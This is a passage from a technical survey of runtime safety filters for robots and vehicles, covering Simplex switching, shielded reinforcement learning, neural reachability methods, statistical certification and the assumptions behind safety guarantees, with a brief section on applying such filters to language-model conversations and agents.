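| 1 | 6.8 m | 10.5 m | 15.2 m |

A filter can use the column that matches the proposed command if it receives that command as an input. If it receives only the state, it has to assume full throttle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, by shrinking the safe set by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of the time step. More frequent updates therefore make the filter less restrictive, as long as the computer can finish each check in time.

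Barrier filters have a similar problem. When a filter lets the margin *h* shrink at a rate of up to *γh*, Hsu and colleagues require *γ* to be less than 1 divided by the control period, because otherwise the loss permitted in one period could exceed the whole margin. This limit still assumes that the rate stays constant during the period.

Borquez tested the one-step expansion of the unsafe set, described earlier, on a simulated robot that moved at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The task controller was designed to ignore the obstacles. With the original unsafe set, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs were safe, depending on the control period. With the expanded set, 67 were safe at a control period of 0.1 seconds, 82 at 0.2, 85 at 0.3 and 86 at 0.4.

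The expansion greatly reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, even though the simulation had an exact model and perfect knowledge of the robot's state. The expansion makes the filter activate early enough, but the fallback also holds each command for a whole control period, while the value function in Borquez's safety proof assumes the fallback can change its command continuously. Longer periods may have given better results because their larger margin also compensated for some of this error. A value function computed in discrete time would address the cause directly.

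### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is simple, but one brief error by the task controller ends the mission. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a rule for returning control to a neural network and retrain the network online after it proposes an unsafe command. They applied the method to a rover in an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

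Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* filters, which return control as soon as the check passes, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate release condition. Unlatched filters can chatter at the boundary of the safe set, as the Hamilton-Jacobi filter does. Frequent switching can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant.

*Hysteresis* reduces chatter by using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. Suppose the car's filter allows for a disturbance of 0.2 but none occurs. The fallback takes over at 3.5 m/s, when the margin is zero, and full braking then increases the margin. If the filter returns control only when the margin reaches 0.5 metres, the fallback brakes for about 0.6 seconds and slows the car to 2.9 m/s. Without the higher threshold, the filter could return control at the next check.

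Another remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, which is how long each controller must stay in control before the system can switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable. An *average* dwell time allows some quick switches as long as they are rare enough. The safety theorem still holds if the fallback stays in control for longer, because the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely.

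Filters can also avoid abrupt changes by blending the task controller's command with the fallback's. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* replaces the switch with a weighted sum. But a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the task controller steers left round a pillar and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that blending is hard to certify and that reachability checks take a lot of computation. It therefore prefers Simplex switching for real-time systems with limited computing power. Barrier and predictive filters also make smaller corrections, but they check the command they apply.

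### Safe but unable to finish

The robot that kept returning to its pocket was in a *deadlock*. Each retreat was safe, but the same sequence repeated and the robot never reached its goal. The safety theorem allows this, since it guarantees only that the system stays within its limits.

Hysteresis can also cause deadlock. If there is no disturbance and the filter allows for none, full braking keeps the car's margin *s* − *v*²/2 constant. A fallback that takes over at zero margin therefore stops the car just short of the wall. If the filter returns control only at a margin of 0.5 metres, the car stays there for ever unless the fallback reverses it.

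When people or other robots are nearby, deadlock often comes from assuming that they will behave as badly as possible. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Some filters adapt their assumptions to the behaviour they observe, for example by expecting fewer sudden movements from a pedestrian who has walked steadily. Hsu and colleagues warn that such filters usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time unless engineers add assumptions about how people behave.

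The task controller can also learn or plan to avoid triggering the safety filter. Hsu and colleagues describe a driving planner that anticipates its filter and swerves gently when another car edges closer, before the filter has to intervene. This makes task and safety less separate, because the planner needs information about the filter.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing how intrusive filters are by measuring how long the fallback is in control, how much the filter changes each command, and how large the safe set is. They also recommend checking whether the filter intervenes close to the boundary. A filter that acts rarely but brakes hard far from any danger may be more disruptive than one that makes many small corrections near the boundary.

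### Training behind a filter

A filter can block unsafe trials during reinforcement learning, which makes it safer to train a controller on real hardware. Computer scientists call this *shielding*, though they often use the term for filters built on simplified models with finitely many states.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter that blocks some actions need not stop the controller from learning the best behaviour, as researchers have worried it would. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm outputs commands and learns from what happens after filtering.

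The argument assumes a perfect filter, the least restrictive one described earlier, which never blocks a safe command. The best safe controller therefore gets the same reward with or without the filter. No controller can get a higher reward with the filter in place, because the filter lets only safe commands through.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
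- Every training run starts in the largest safe set.
- The environment's rules do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind.
- The same filter remains in place after training.

An overly strict filter can lower the best achievable result. For example, if the car's filter allows only states with *s* ≥ *v*², the car cannot exceed 2.8 m/s at 8 metres, however long it trains. The theorem also covers only the eventual result, not how long training takes to reach it.

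Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive quickly round a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter used a neural network's estimate of the safety value. The other simulated a learned fallback and accepted a command only if the robot could still come to a safe stop. They compared the filters with two standard learning methods, using five random seeds for each method.

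The filter that simulated a stop had no safety violations in either task. The one that relied on the neural network's estimate had some, but fewer than either standard method. Both filtered controllers matched or exceeded the standard methods' final performance. In the circle task, the robot also learned faster and reached a higher final score with the simulation-based filter, probably because it wasted no time on attempts that ended at the wall.

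The experiments suggest that an approximate filter can be permissive enough for good performance, at least for a robot that can always make itself safe by stopping. They do not test the theorem directly, because neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense.

### Coming to rely on the filter

A controller trained behind a safety filter may not learn to be safe without it. If the car's controller holds the throttle open and the filter brakes in time, the controller receives the same reward as one that brakes for itself, so training does not favor learning to brake.

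*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that a controller trained with a safety filter may perform badly without it, but that this is not a problem if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so the controller learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

A controller that has always relied on the filter to brake makes the filter a single point of failure, even while the filter is on. If a software fault disables the filter, that controller may not drive safely, whereas a careful controller still might.

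Hsu and colleagues describe one remedy that includes the safety value in the training reward. This reduced the number of interventions, but it makes safety and performance compete within the same reward. *FAITH* (2026) instead keeps safety out of the task reward and lets the controller adapt to the filter's interventions. It also trains the filter alongside the controller, holding the filter fixed during each update of the controller. Because the filter changes between updates, the optimality theorem does not strictly apply during training.

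Engineers who plan to remove the filter can do so gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that removing a shield suddenly leaves the agent too reliant on it. The paper instead applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent begins to experience the penalties for unsafe actions. This makes sense only where those actions are undesirable but not dangerous, because the agent has to take some of them to learn from the penalties.

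### When a runtime check is the wrong tool

A filter adds software and hardware that need testing, can fail and may give attackers another way in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller can do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. A thermostat with a few fixed rules, for example, does not need a second controller to supervise it. They also consider a filter unnecessary where failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission.

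Engineers cannot always build a sound filter where one would be useful. They need to describe failure as a set of states, predict how commands change the system's state, and find a fallback that works from the state in which the filter takes over. A drone that has flown too far to return on its remaining battery, with nowhere safe to land, has no such fallback. A filter installed at that point cannot make the drone safe, because it would have had to reject the earlier command that took the drone past its last safe turning point.

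## Safe sets learned by neural networks

A filter can stop a drone from flying past its last safe turning point only if someone has worked out where that point is. Engineers can compute this on a grid for a machine with a few state variables, but a four-legged robot may have 36. Even two grid points per variable would mean 2³⁶ points, about 69 billion, and that grid would still be too coarse to locate the edge of the safe set.

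A neural network can replace the grid. It takes a state and returns an estimate of the safety value, and unlike a grid, its size need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. Engineers train it on sampled states, but nobody knows how wrong the estimate is between the samples.

### Fitting a network to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced *DeepReach* in 2021. The true value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality at every state and time, so the amount by which a network violates it can serve as a training signal, with no need for solved examples. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, write the estimate as

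*V*_θ(*x*, *t*) = *g*(*x*) + (*T* − *t*) · *O*_θ(*x*, *t*),

where *O*_θ is the network's output and θ its weights. At the final time *T* the last term vanishes, so the estimate equals the safety margin *g* there whatever the weights are. Training minimises the average, over random states and times, of

| min{ ∂*V*_θ/∂*t* + *H*(*x*, ∇*V*_θ), *g*(*x*) − *V*_θ(*x*, *t*) } |.

Suppose a network for the car outputs *V* = *s* − *v*²/4, which subtracts only half the true stopping distance. At 3 m/s, this estimate falls by 1.5 metres per second even under full braking, whereas the true value stays constant. The loss at that state is 1.5, and the next update changes the weights to reduce it.

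A network can have a low average loss and still give the wrong solution. In the corridor example from the Hamilton-Jacobi section, every zigzag satisfied the equation except at its kinks, and random samples almost never land on a kink. Training therefore starts with times close to *T*, where the solution is known, and works gradually backwards.

The plain method can still fail on easy-looking problems. Feng, Qiu and Bansal tried it on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling, and it learned a wildly overoptimistic safe set. Their remedy is to add approximate answers from predictive control:

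1. Pick a random state and simulate 100 random variations of an input sequence.
2. Keep the sequence with the largest worst-case margin along its path, and vary that one. Do this ten times.
3. Use the best margin found as a label for the starting state.

Each label is a value that some input sequence achieves, so apart from time-step errors, a label can be too low but not too high. The network first trains on the labels alone, then on the labels and the equation together. In a final phase, the loss weights states wrongly marked safe 100 times more heavily.

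The table shows the share of states that each method could certify as safe, using a statistical test explained below.

| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | Labels alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Racing car on a track | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71% | 43% | 94% |
| Network of one uncontrolled and 39 controlled variables | 40 | 38% | – | 97% |

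For the first drone, the true share calculated on a grid was 26 per cent, so the combined method found nearly all of it. The racing car has fewer variables than the quadrotor but needed more data and training time, because its track has a complicated shape and its dynamics change abruptly.

Used as a filter, the learned value function kept the simulated racing car on the track in all 30 runs of 25 seconds. Without it, the task controller crashed the car every time, after 36 metres on average. These problems had no disturbance, and the networks covered a horizon of only 1 to 1.2 seconds. That is about long enough for this car to stop from its top speed of 8 m/s, but a machine that brakes more slowly would need a longer horizon.

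Both versions of DeepReach also need the best input and the worst disturbance at every training point. These can be calculated with a formula for simple models, but other models need a numerical search. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the method to those models by deriving the training gradients without differentiating through the search.

### Learning by trial and error against an adversary

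Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator that returns the next state. It can use the backward recursion for the safety value, but without a horizon that recursion has false solutions. For example, if the margin *g* never falls below −1, a value of −1 at every state satisfies the recursion, which would mean that every state is doomed.

In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues removed the ambiguity with a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. With a disturbance, the recursion becomes

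*V*(*x*) = (1 − *γ*) *g*(*x*) + *γ* min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }.

Each exact update now multiplies the largest error by at most *γ*, so the updates converge to a single solution. But that solution belongs to a slightly different problem, because the discount gives extra weight to the present margin and makes the value too high. The whole-number car at distance 5 and speed 4 cannot stay safe, and its true value is −1. Its discounted value is −0.90 with *γ* = 0.99, −0.05 with 0.9, and 0.81 with 0.8, at which point it would be classified as safe. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* that training on the discounted recursion does not certify a safe set, even without approximation errors.

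The disturbance needs a player of its own. ISAACS, a method that Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, trains three networks together. A *critic* *Q*(*x*, *u*, *d*) estimates the safety value after input *u* and disturbance *d*. One *actor* network picks inputs that raise *Q*, and another picks disturbances that lower it. Oh and colleagues, who use this approach for their robust barrier functions, train the critic by minimising the average of

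( *Q*(*x*, *u*, *d*) − (1 − *γ*) *g*(*x*′) − *γ* min{ *g*(*x*′), *Q*(*x*′, *u*′, *d*′) } )²,

where *x*′ is the next state and *u*′ and *d*′ are the actors' choices there.

On a grid, the program can try every disturbance. A learned adversary may miss the worst one, in which case the critic's estimate of the value is too high. Updating the adversary faster than the controller helps by keeping the adversary close to its best response. Under certain conditions this provably converges, but only to a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy slightly.

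Oh and colleagues found another weakness. The adversary learns to beat one fallback, but a filter that adjusts commands slightly will produce inputs that the fallback never used. They therefore trained another adversary against controllers saved from many training runs. Their filter picks the command closest to the task controller's among those whose worst-case *Q* is at least a chosen fraction of the current value. Such a command always exists if the value function is exact. The filter needs no formula for the dynamics at runtime.

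The quadruped reported earlier, which stayed safe in all 50 trials, was a simulated Unitree Go2 with twelve joint commands. The adversary could push anywhere on its torso, in any direction, with up to 50 newtons, and the robot failed if any corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The result shows safety against that learned adversary, but a more effective one might still topple the robot.

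### Training without gradients or moving targets

Each method has a typical way of failing. DeepReach depends on the slope of the value function, which is hard to learn where the function has kinks. In adversarial training, the critic and both actors change at once, and each one's target depends on the others. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*.

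The method splits the horizon into short windows and trains the networks for the last one first. Once those networks converge, the method freezes them, so the preceding window has a fixed target.

Within a window, the program finds good actions by comparison. If inputs enter the dynamics linearly and each has its own limits, the best choice in continuous time is always an extreme, such as full braking or full throttle. The program therefore tries both extremes of each input and picks the one that leads to the higher value. For each disturbance, it picks the one that leads to the lower value. With four inputs and two disturbances, this takes only 12 evaluations per state. The actor networks then learn to copy these choices through ordinary supervised learning.

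In one test, two cars with a total of ten state variables had to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle, so one had to give way early. The new method succeeded from 99.7 per cent of starting states, compared with 2.5 per cent for DeepReach with predictive-control labels and 3.5 per cent for a reinforcement-learning method. In another test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate. The new method certified 3.7 per cent of all states as safe, and the other two certified none. The figure is low partly because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states.

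On a network with 80 variables and a known exact solution, the new method was about as accurate as DeepReach with labels, and the reinforcement-learning method was much less accurate. The older method had done very well on the pillar and the racetrack a year earlier, but it failed on both of the other new tests. Two of the older method's three inventors also worked on the new one, so independent benchmarks would be better evidence of how either method performs on an unfamiliar machine.

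The method also works with images. The team trained a filter for a simulated racing car on 128-by-128-pixel overhead images of the track in about an hour. In 50 trials of 40 seconds each, the filtered car never crashed, on familiar or unfamiliar tracks, while the unfiltered controller crashed in about half. A physical model car with the filter then completed ten laps on a new track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. Without the filter, it collided three times in the first lap.

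### One network for many tracks and road surfaces

A value function normally applies to only one track and one level of grip. Sahin and colleagues used the gradient-free method to train the adjustable filter mentioned earlier for a car with eight state variables. The network's inputs are the positions of the track edges for the next 254 metres, the grip and the size of the disturbance.

The simulated tests covered 11 tracks that were not used to train the filter, with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. Without the filter, the car left the track in every run. It never did so with the filter, provided the filter was given the correct friction coefficient. The filtered car's speed was within 0.09 m/s of its speed with filters trained for each track.

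The filter often failed when its friction coefficient was wrong. When the true coefficient was 0.92, the car left the track in 40 per cent of runs if the filter's value was 0.2 too low and in 43 per cent if it was 0.2 too high. An error of 0.3 in either direction raised this to about 90 per cent.

Surprisingly, assuming too little grip was as bad as assuming too much. For the car driving at a wall, assuming weaker brakes gave an inner approximation, because braking harder than expected only helps. A car in a bend can also fail by turning more sharply than predicted, so an underestimate is not automatically cautious. The calculation is safe against misjudged grip only if it covers a range of grip levels and what the car would do at each.

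The team also installed the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the marked course. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, often reversing the steering near the edge. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the course in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and close to the limit of the tyres, but the filter did not check whether the wheels also stayed inside. Sahin and colleagues call the learned set uncertified.

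### Proving a small network safe

A network can sometimes be proved safe after training. Li and colleagues use a critic *Q*(*x*, *u*) for systems without disturbance, and look for a proof of two conditions. With the sign convention used here, they are:

- If *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0, the state *x* is within its limits.
- If *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0, then at the next state some input *u*′ again gives *Q* ≥ 0.

Together, these conditions mean that an accepted command always leaves another acceptable command available. A solver searches the whole space of states and inputs for a counterexample. Each ReLU in the network can be on or off, so the search time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. If the solver finds a counterexample, the engineers train the network on it and try again. If it proves that none exists, the set is safe for that model.

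Repeated correction tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes to nothing. This happened to an ordinary network on all four test systems. Li and colleagues designed a network that multiplies features computed from the state by features computed from both the state and the input. After verification, its safe sets kept between 67 and 90 per cent of their original size.

These networks had 2,560 parameters and three to six inputs. The DeepReach networks described above have over half a million parameters, about 200 times as many.

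Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, make the filter itself easier to analyse by giving it the form of the quadratic program in a predictive safety filter, with coefficients chosen by reinforcement learning. One further optimisation then checks whether any state in the safe set, with any proposed command, could lead out of it. This verification needs a model of the system, although training does not, and it covers only linear systems. It also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program fully, whereas in training the solver stops after about ten iterations.

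### Treating the network as an untrusted adviser

For larger networks, engineers can check the network's outputs instead of the network itself. In model predictive shielding, the learned network is the fallback controller, and the shield simulates the fallback's escape maneuver before passing each command. A bad network makes the shield intervene too often, but does not make it accept a command when the simulated escape ends in a crash.

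The wheeled-robot filter from the previous section, which had no violations, worked this way. *Gameplay filters*, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues developed from ISAACS, apply the same idea to robots under disturbance by simulating the learned fallback against the learned adversary at each step.

How much this proves depends on the simulation. A forward reachable set that encloses the effect of every allowed disturbance gives a guarantee, but is hard to compute for a walking robot. Simulating a single contest against the learned adversary takes much less computation, but rules out only the attack that the adversary chose. Both methods also rely on the simulator's model.

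### Counting failures among sampled states

The third option is statistical, and engineers accept only states with *V*_θ(*x*) > *δ* rather than every state with a positive estimate. They sample states from this smaller set, simulate the learned fallback from each one, and raise *δ* until failures are rare enough.

The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Suppose a fraction *ε* of the accepted states actually lead to failure. The chance that *N* independent samples all miss them is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. To be able to say, with confidence 1 − *β*, that the failure rate is below *ε*, engineers need this chance to be at most *β*:

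*N* ≥ ln *β* / ln(1 − *ε*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Samples needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999999 | about 13,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | about 36,800 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999999 | about 14 billion |

Much higher confidence requires only moderately more samples. The extreme level in the third row, which Feng, Qiu and Bansal used for the certified shares in their table, requires less than three times as many as the second row. Lowering the failure rate increases the number of samples faster, since halving the rate doubles the number. At a millisecond each, 14 billion simulations would take one processor 160 days.

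By the same formula, the quadruped's 50 safe trials rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers who try several values of *δ* on the same samples need to correct for that choice or test the final value on new samples.

### Why a low failure rate may not protect a single trip

The failure rate is an average over the states that the engineers sampled, usually at random, which is not how a machine visits states in use.

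Suppose a network classifies the car's states as safe or unsafe, for distances of 0 to 50 metres from the wall and speeds of 0 to 5 m/s. Its only errors are in a strip just outside the parabola, where it accepts states in which the car is up to 4 centimetres too close to the wall to stop. Less than 0.09 per cent of the states it accepts lead to failure.

If the network filters a task controller that always drives at the wall, the filter does not intervene until the car reaches the edge of the accepted set, where all the errors are. The car can end up in the strip on every trip and hit the wall at up to 0.28 m/s. The failure rate is still below 1 in 1,000, but it measures how often the fallback fails from a random state, and the least restrictive filter switches to the fallback in the states where it is most likely to fail.

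Sampling starting states from real trips would help, but a new task controller would make different trips. Even a small failure rate matters over many takeovers by the fallback. If each takeover had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, a machine with 1,000 takeovers would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. A margin *δ* larger than the network's greatest error would remove the problem, but random sampling cannot establish how large that error is.

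### Learning from images what counts as a spill

Some failures are easy to see but hard to define mathematically. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but no one has a convenient list of state variables for the bag or equations for how it folds.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a method that learns both the dynamics and the failure set from camera images. A *world model* compresses the images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images marks latent states that show a failure. The method then applies the discounted safety recursion inside the world model, so the robot does not have to cause real spills while the filter learns.

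The first test used a simulated car, for which the correct answer was known. Starting from 250 states where an exact controller could avoid an obstacle, the image-based fallback avoided it in 240 cases, and a fallback trained on the true state did so in 246. In a simulated task with blocks, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot knocked over a block from 36 to 20 per cent. In one recorded sequence, the filter marked failure as unavoidable when the blocks started to tip, 14 steps before they had fallen.

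A filter trained on 1,300 recorded attempts reduced how often a real robot arm spilled Skittles from a bag. With a deliberately poor task controller, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. With a good controller, the filter caused no additional problems.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it started to intervene but could not prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, but the world model had not learned how the new bags move.

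### Avoiding what the world model cannot predict

A world model can give a confident prediction in a situation for which it has no data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a region missing from the training data, but the model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place.

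Their filter treats the unfamiliar as a kind of failure. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement *u* measures how unfamiliar the transition is. The safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*) },

where ℓ(*z*) is the classifier's margin at latent state *z*, *κ* is a positive scaling factor, and *ε* is now the highest disagreement allowed. The recursion then steers away from both visible failures and unpredictable situations.

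The team sets *ε* using recorded runs held out from training, so that most transitions in familiar runs fall below it. This limits how often the filter rejects a familiar situation, but not how often it accepts a dangerous one, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations.

The researchers tested the new filter on a robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. Of these replays, 82 per cent still ended in failure with the earlier filter, compared with 8 per cent with the new one. In a simulated block-pulling task, the failure rate was 41 per cent without a filter, 30 per cent with the earlier one and 20 per cent with the new one. The extra caution also made the robot run out of time more often, in 8 per cent of runs instead of 1 per cent.

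If even the fallback would have an unpredictable outcome, the robot stops and asks for help. It did so when the scene looked very different from the training images, but carried on when only the colour of a block had changed. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but an aircraft has no equivalent.

### Conversations and language-model agents

A few researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Bajcsy and Fisac proposed this in *Human-AI Safety* (2024), treating a conversation as a system whose state changes with each message, with the user's replies as the disturbance. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), Hu, Robey and Liu trained a neural barrier function to detect harmful requests that build up over several messages. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya and colleagues tested learned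 filters on language-model agents in simulated driving and online commerce. The filters replaced risky actions with safer ones instead of only blocking them.

These filters have the same weakness as the one for the bag of sweets, because a learned classifier or simulator has to define what counts as harm. The disturbance is also harder to bound, because nobody has a limit on what a user may type next like the one engineers can measure for wind strength.

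## What the guarantee assumes about models, sensors and other agents

Engineers can measure wind, but they still have to decide how much wind to prepare for. A proof that a filter keeps a machine safe rests on many such decisions. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The failure set contains everything that counts as failure.
2. The model and its disturbance bound cover everything that the machine and its surroundings can do.
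3. The filter knows the state well enough.
4. The computation is correct and finishes on time.
5. The system starts in the safe set.

Therefore, the system never enters the failure set.

The theorems in earlier sections prove that the safety guarantee holds if its assumptions are true. Whether they are true of a particular car on a particular road is an empirical question.

### A failure that nobody listed

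Suppose a railway line runs just in front of the wall. The failure set includes reaching the wall but not being hit by a train, so the car's filter treats any car stopped short of the wall as safe. It may therefore stop the car on the tracks, even though every calculation is correct.

Engineers often narrow the failure set on purpose. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues tested a filter on a quadrotor whose only limits were the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. A separate controller stabilised the vehicle's sideways motion, so the guarantee did not cover drifting into a wall.

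The best reply is that anyone can inspect an explicit failure set. If someone notices that the railway is missing, they can add it, and the engineers can recompute the safe set. But no one can prove by calculation that the list of failures is complete.

### Parts of the machine that the model leaves out

The braking parabola is correct only if the brakes engage instantly. If they take 0.3 seconds to engage, a car moving at 3.8 m/s travels another 1.1 metres before it starts to slow. Its total stopping distance is then about 8.4 metres instead of 7.2, so it would hit a wall 8 metres away.

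Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, show the same problem on a simulated two-joint robot arm. They designed the arm's filter as if the motor currents settled instantly, then tested it with ten values of motor inductance, which slows the current's response. The arm stayed within its limits when inductance was low but broke them when it was high, even though the filter had a safety margin.

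Their theorem gives engineers a way to justify this kind of simplification. If the omitted part settles fast enough and the filter keeps a margin, the whole system stays safe from a somewhat smaller set of starting states, and that set grows as the omitted part settles faster.

### Learning the disturbance bound from data

A disturbance bound has to rest on evidence, so Fisac and colleagues estimate it while the machine operates:

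1. Measure how the machine accelerates and subtract what the model predicted. The difference is a measurement of the disturbance at that state.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements. At each state it gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which is typically larger where there are few data.
3. Set the bound a chosen number of standard deviations either side of the estimate. Three standard deviations give 99.7 per cent confidence at that state.
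4. Solve the Hamilton-Jacobi game with this bound to get a safe set and a fallback.
5. Repeat as more data arrive.

Suppose the estimate for the car is 0.05 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bound then runs from −0.1 to 0.2, and the highest safe speed at 8 metres is about 3.6 m/s. If more driving reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the upper limit falls to 0.11 and the highest safe speed rises to about 3.8 m/s.

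The 99.7 per cent applies to each state separately. If the errors at 1,000 states were independent, the chance that the bound held at all of them would be about 5 per cent. Errors at neighbouring states are usually related, so the actual chance is higher, but still below 99.7 per cent.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the fallback can keep the system's safety value from falling below a given level, anywhere between zero and its current value. This requires the bound to hold at every state whose safety value equals that level, but the bound can be wrong elsewhere.

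### When observations contradict the bound

Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the filter uses each new measurement to update the probability that the true disturbance lies within the old bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback takes over, even if the system is well inside its computed safe set. The task controller regains control when the probability recovers.

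Ideally, the filter would check the bound across a whole surface of equal safety value. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so Fisac and colleagues also offer a faster check of the current state alone. They acknowledge that this check does not ensure safety globally.

The framework was tested on quadrotors learning to follow a vertical path. The model had two state variables, height and vertical speed. In one flight, a quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to fly without crashing. In another, it began with a conservative bound and enlarged its safe set as it collected data.

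The researchers then turned on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground despite its robust fallback, but with the check it detected that the bound was wrong and retreated from the disturbed region.

*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) points out that when the fan came on, the quadrotor withdrew to a smaller part of its existing safe set instead of recomputing the set. This was quick but overly conservative. The paper instead updates the previous safe set with the new data, and demonstrates this in simulation.

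### What past data cannot cover

The quadrotor had room to retreat when its measurements changed, but a car may get no useful warning. Suppose a car has learned on dry roads that its brakes always deliver at least 0.8 m/s², and it is 8 metres from the wall at 3.5 m/s. The road ahead is wet, so the brakes can deliver only 0.5 m/s². The car discovers this when it brakes, and it hits the wall at about 2.1 m/s. If it had coasted until then, its earlier measurements would have contained no information about the brakes.

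Fisac and colleagues also treat the disturbance as a fixed function of the state. Switching on a fan breaks this assumption, because the force is now different at the same height and speed. They suggest giving recent data more weight, which helps with gradual changes but not sudden ones.

A learned bound also depends on the kind of function engineers assume. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, a common method, is overconfident if engineers choose the wrong set of functions to combine. A Gaussian process built on the assumption that grip varies smoothly along a road can likewise underestimate the uncertainty at a patch of ice between two measurements taken on dry road.

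The best safeguard is to keep the system in states for which it has good data. This makes it less likely to encounter an unfamiliar state, but a new disturbance could still occur in a familiar one.

### Planning only where neural networks agree

UPSi, the filter from *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, rejects plans that pass through poorly understood states. It uses five neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the amount of random noise around it. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the filter calculates, for each state variable,

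certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions).

If the noise variance is 0.04 and the variance between predictions is 0.01, the certainty is 0.8. A valid plan has to keep the average certainty above a threshold (0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments), stay within the limits and end in a terminal set.

The filter encloses the possible future states in ellipsoids. The paper proves that these contain every state the system can reach if, in the region that counts as certain, the networks are right on average and never underestimate the noise. The proof also requires known limits on how abruptly the dynamics and the noise can change. In a test with a simulated cart balancing a pole, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 runs.

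For the learning experiments, the researchers left out the allowance for linearisation error and checked certainty only along the centre of each plan. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantee. The table compares the simplified filter with XMPSC, an earlier neural-network filter with no certainty requirement. The times are averages for each training run, and the range covers eight runs.

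| Task | State variables | No valid plan, UPSi | No valid plan, XMPSC | UPSi's time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.04% of steps | 0.56% | 0.04 to 0.1 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.3 to 1.7 s |
| Drone | 12 | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10 to 26 s |

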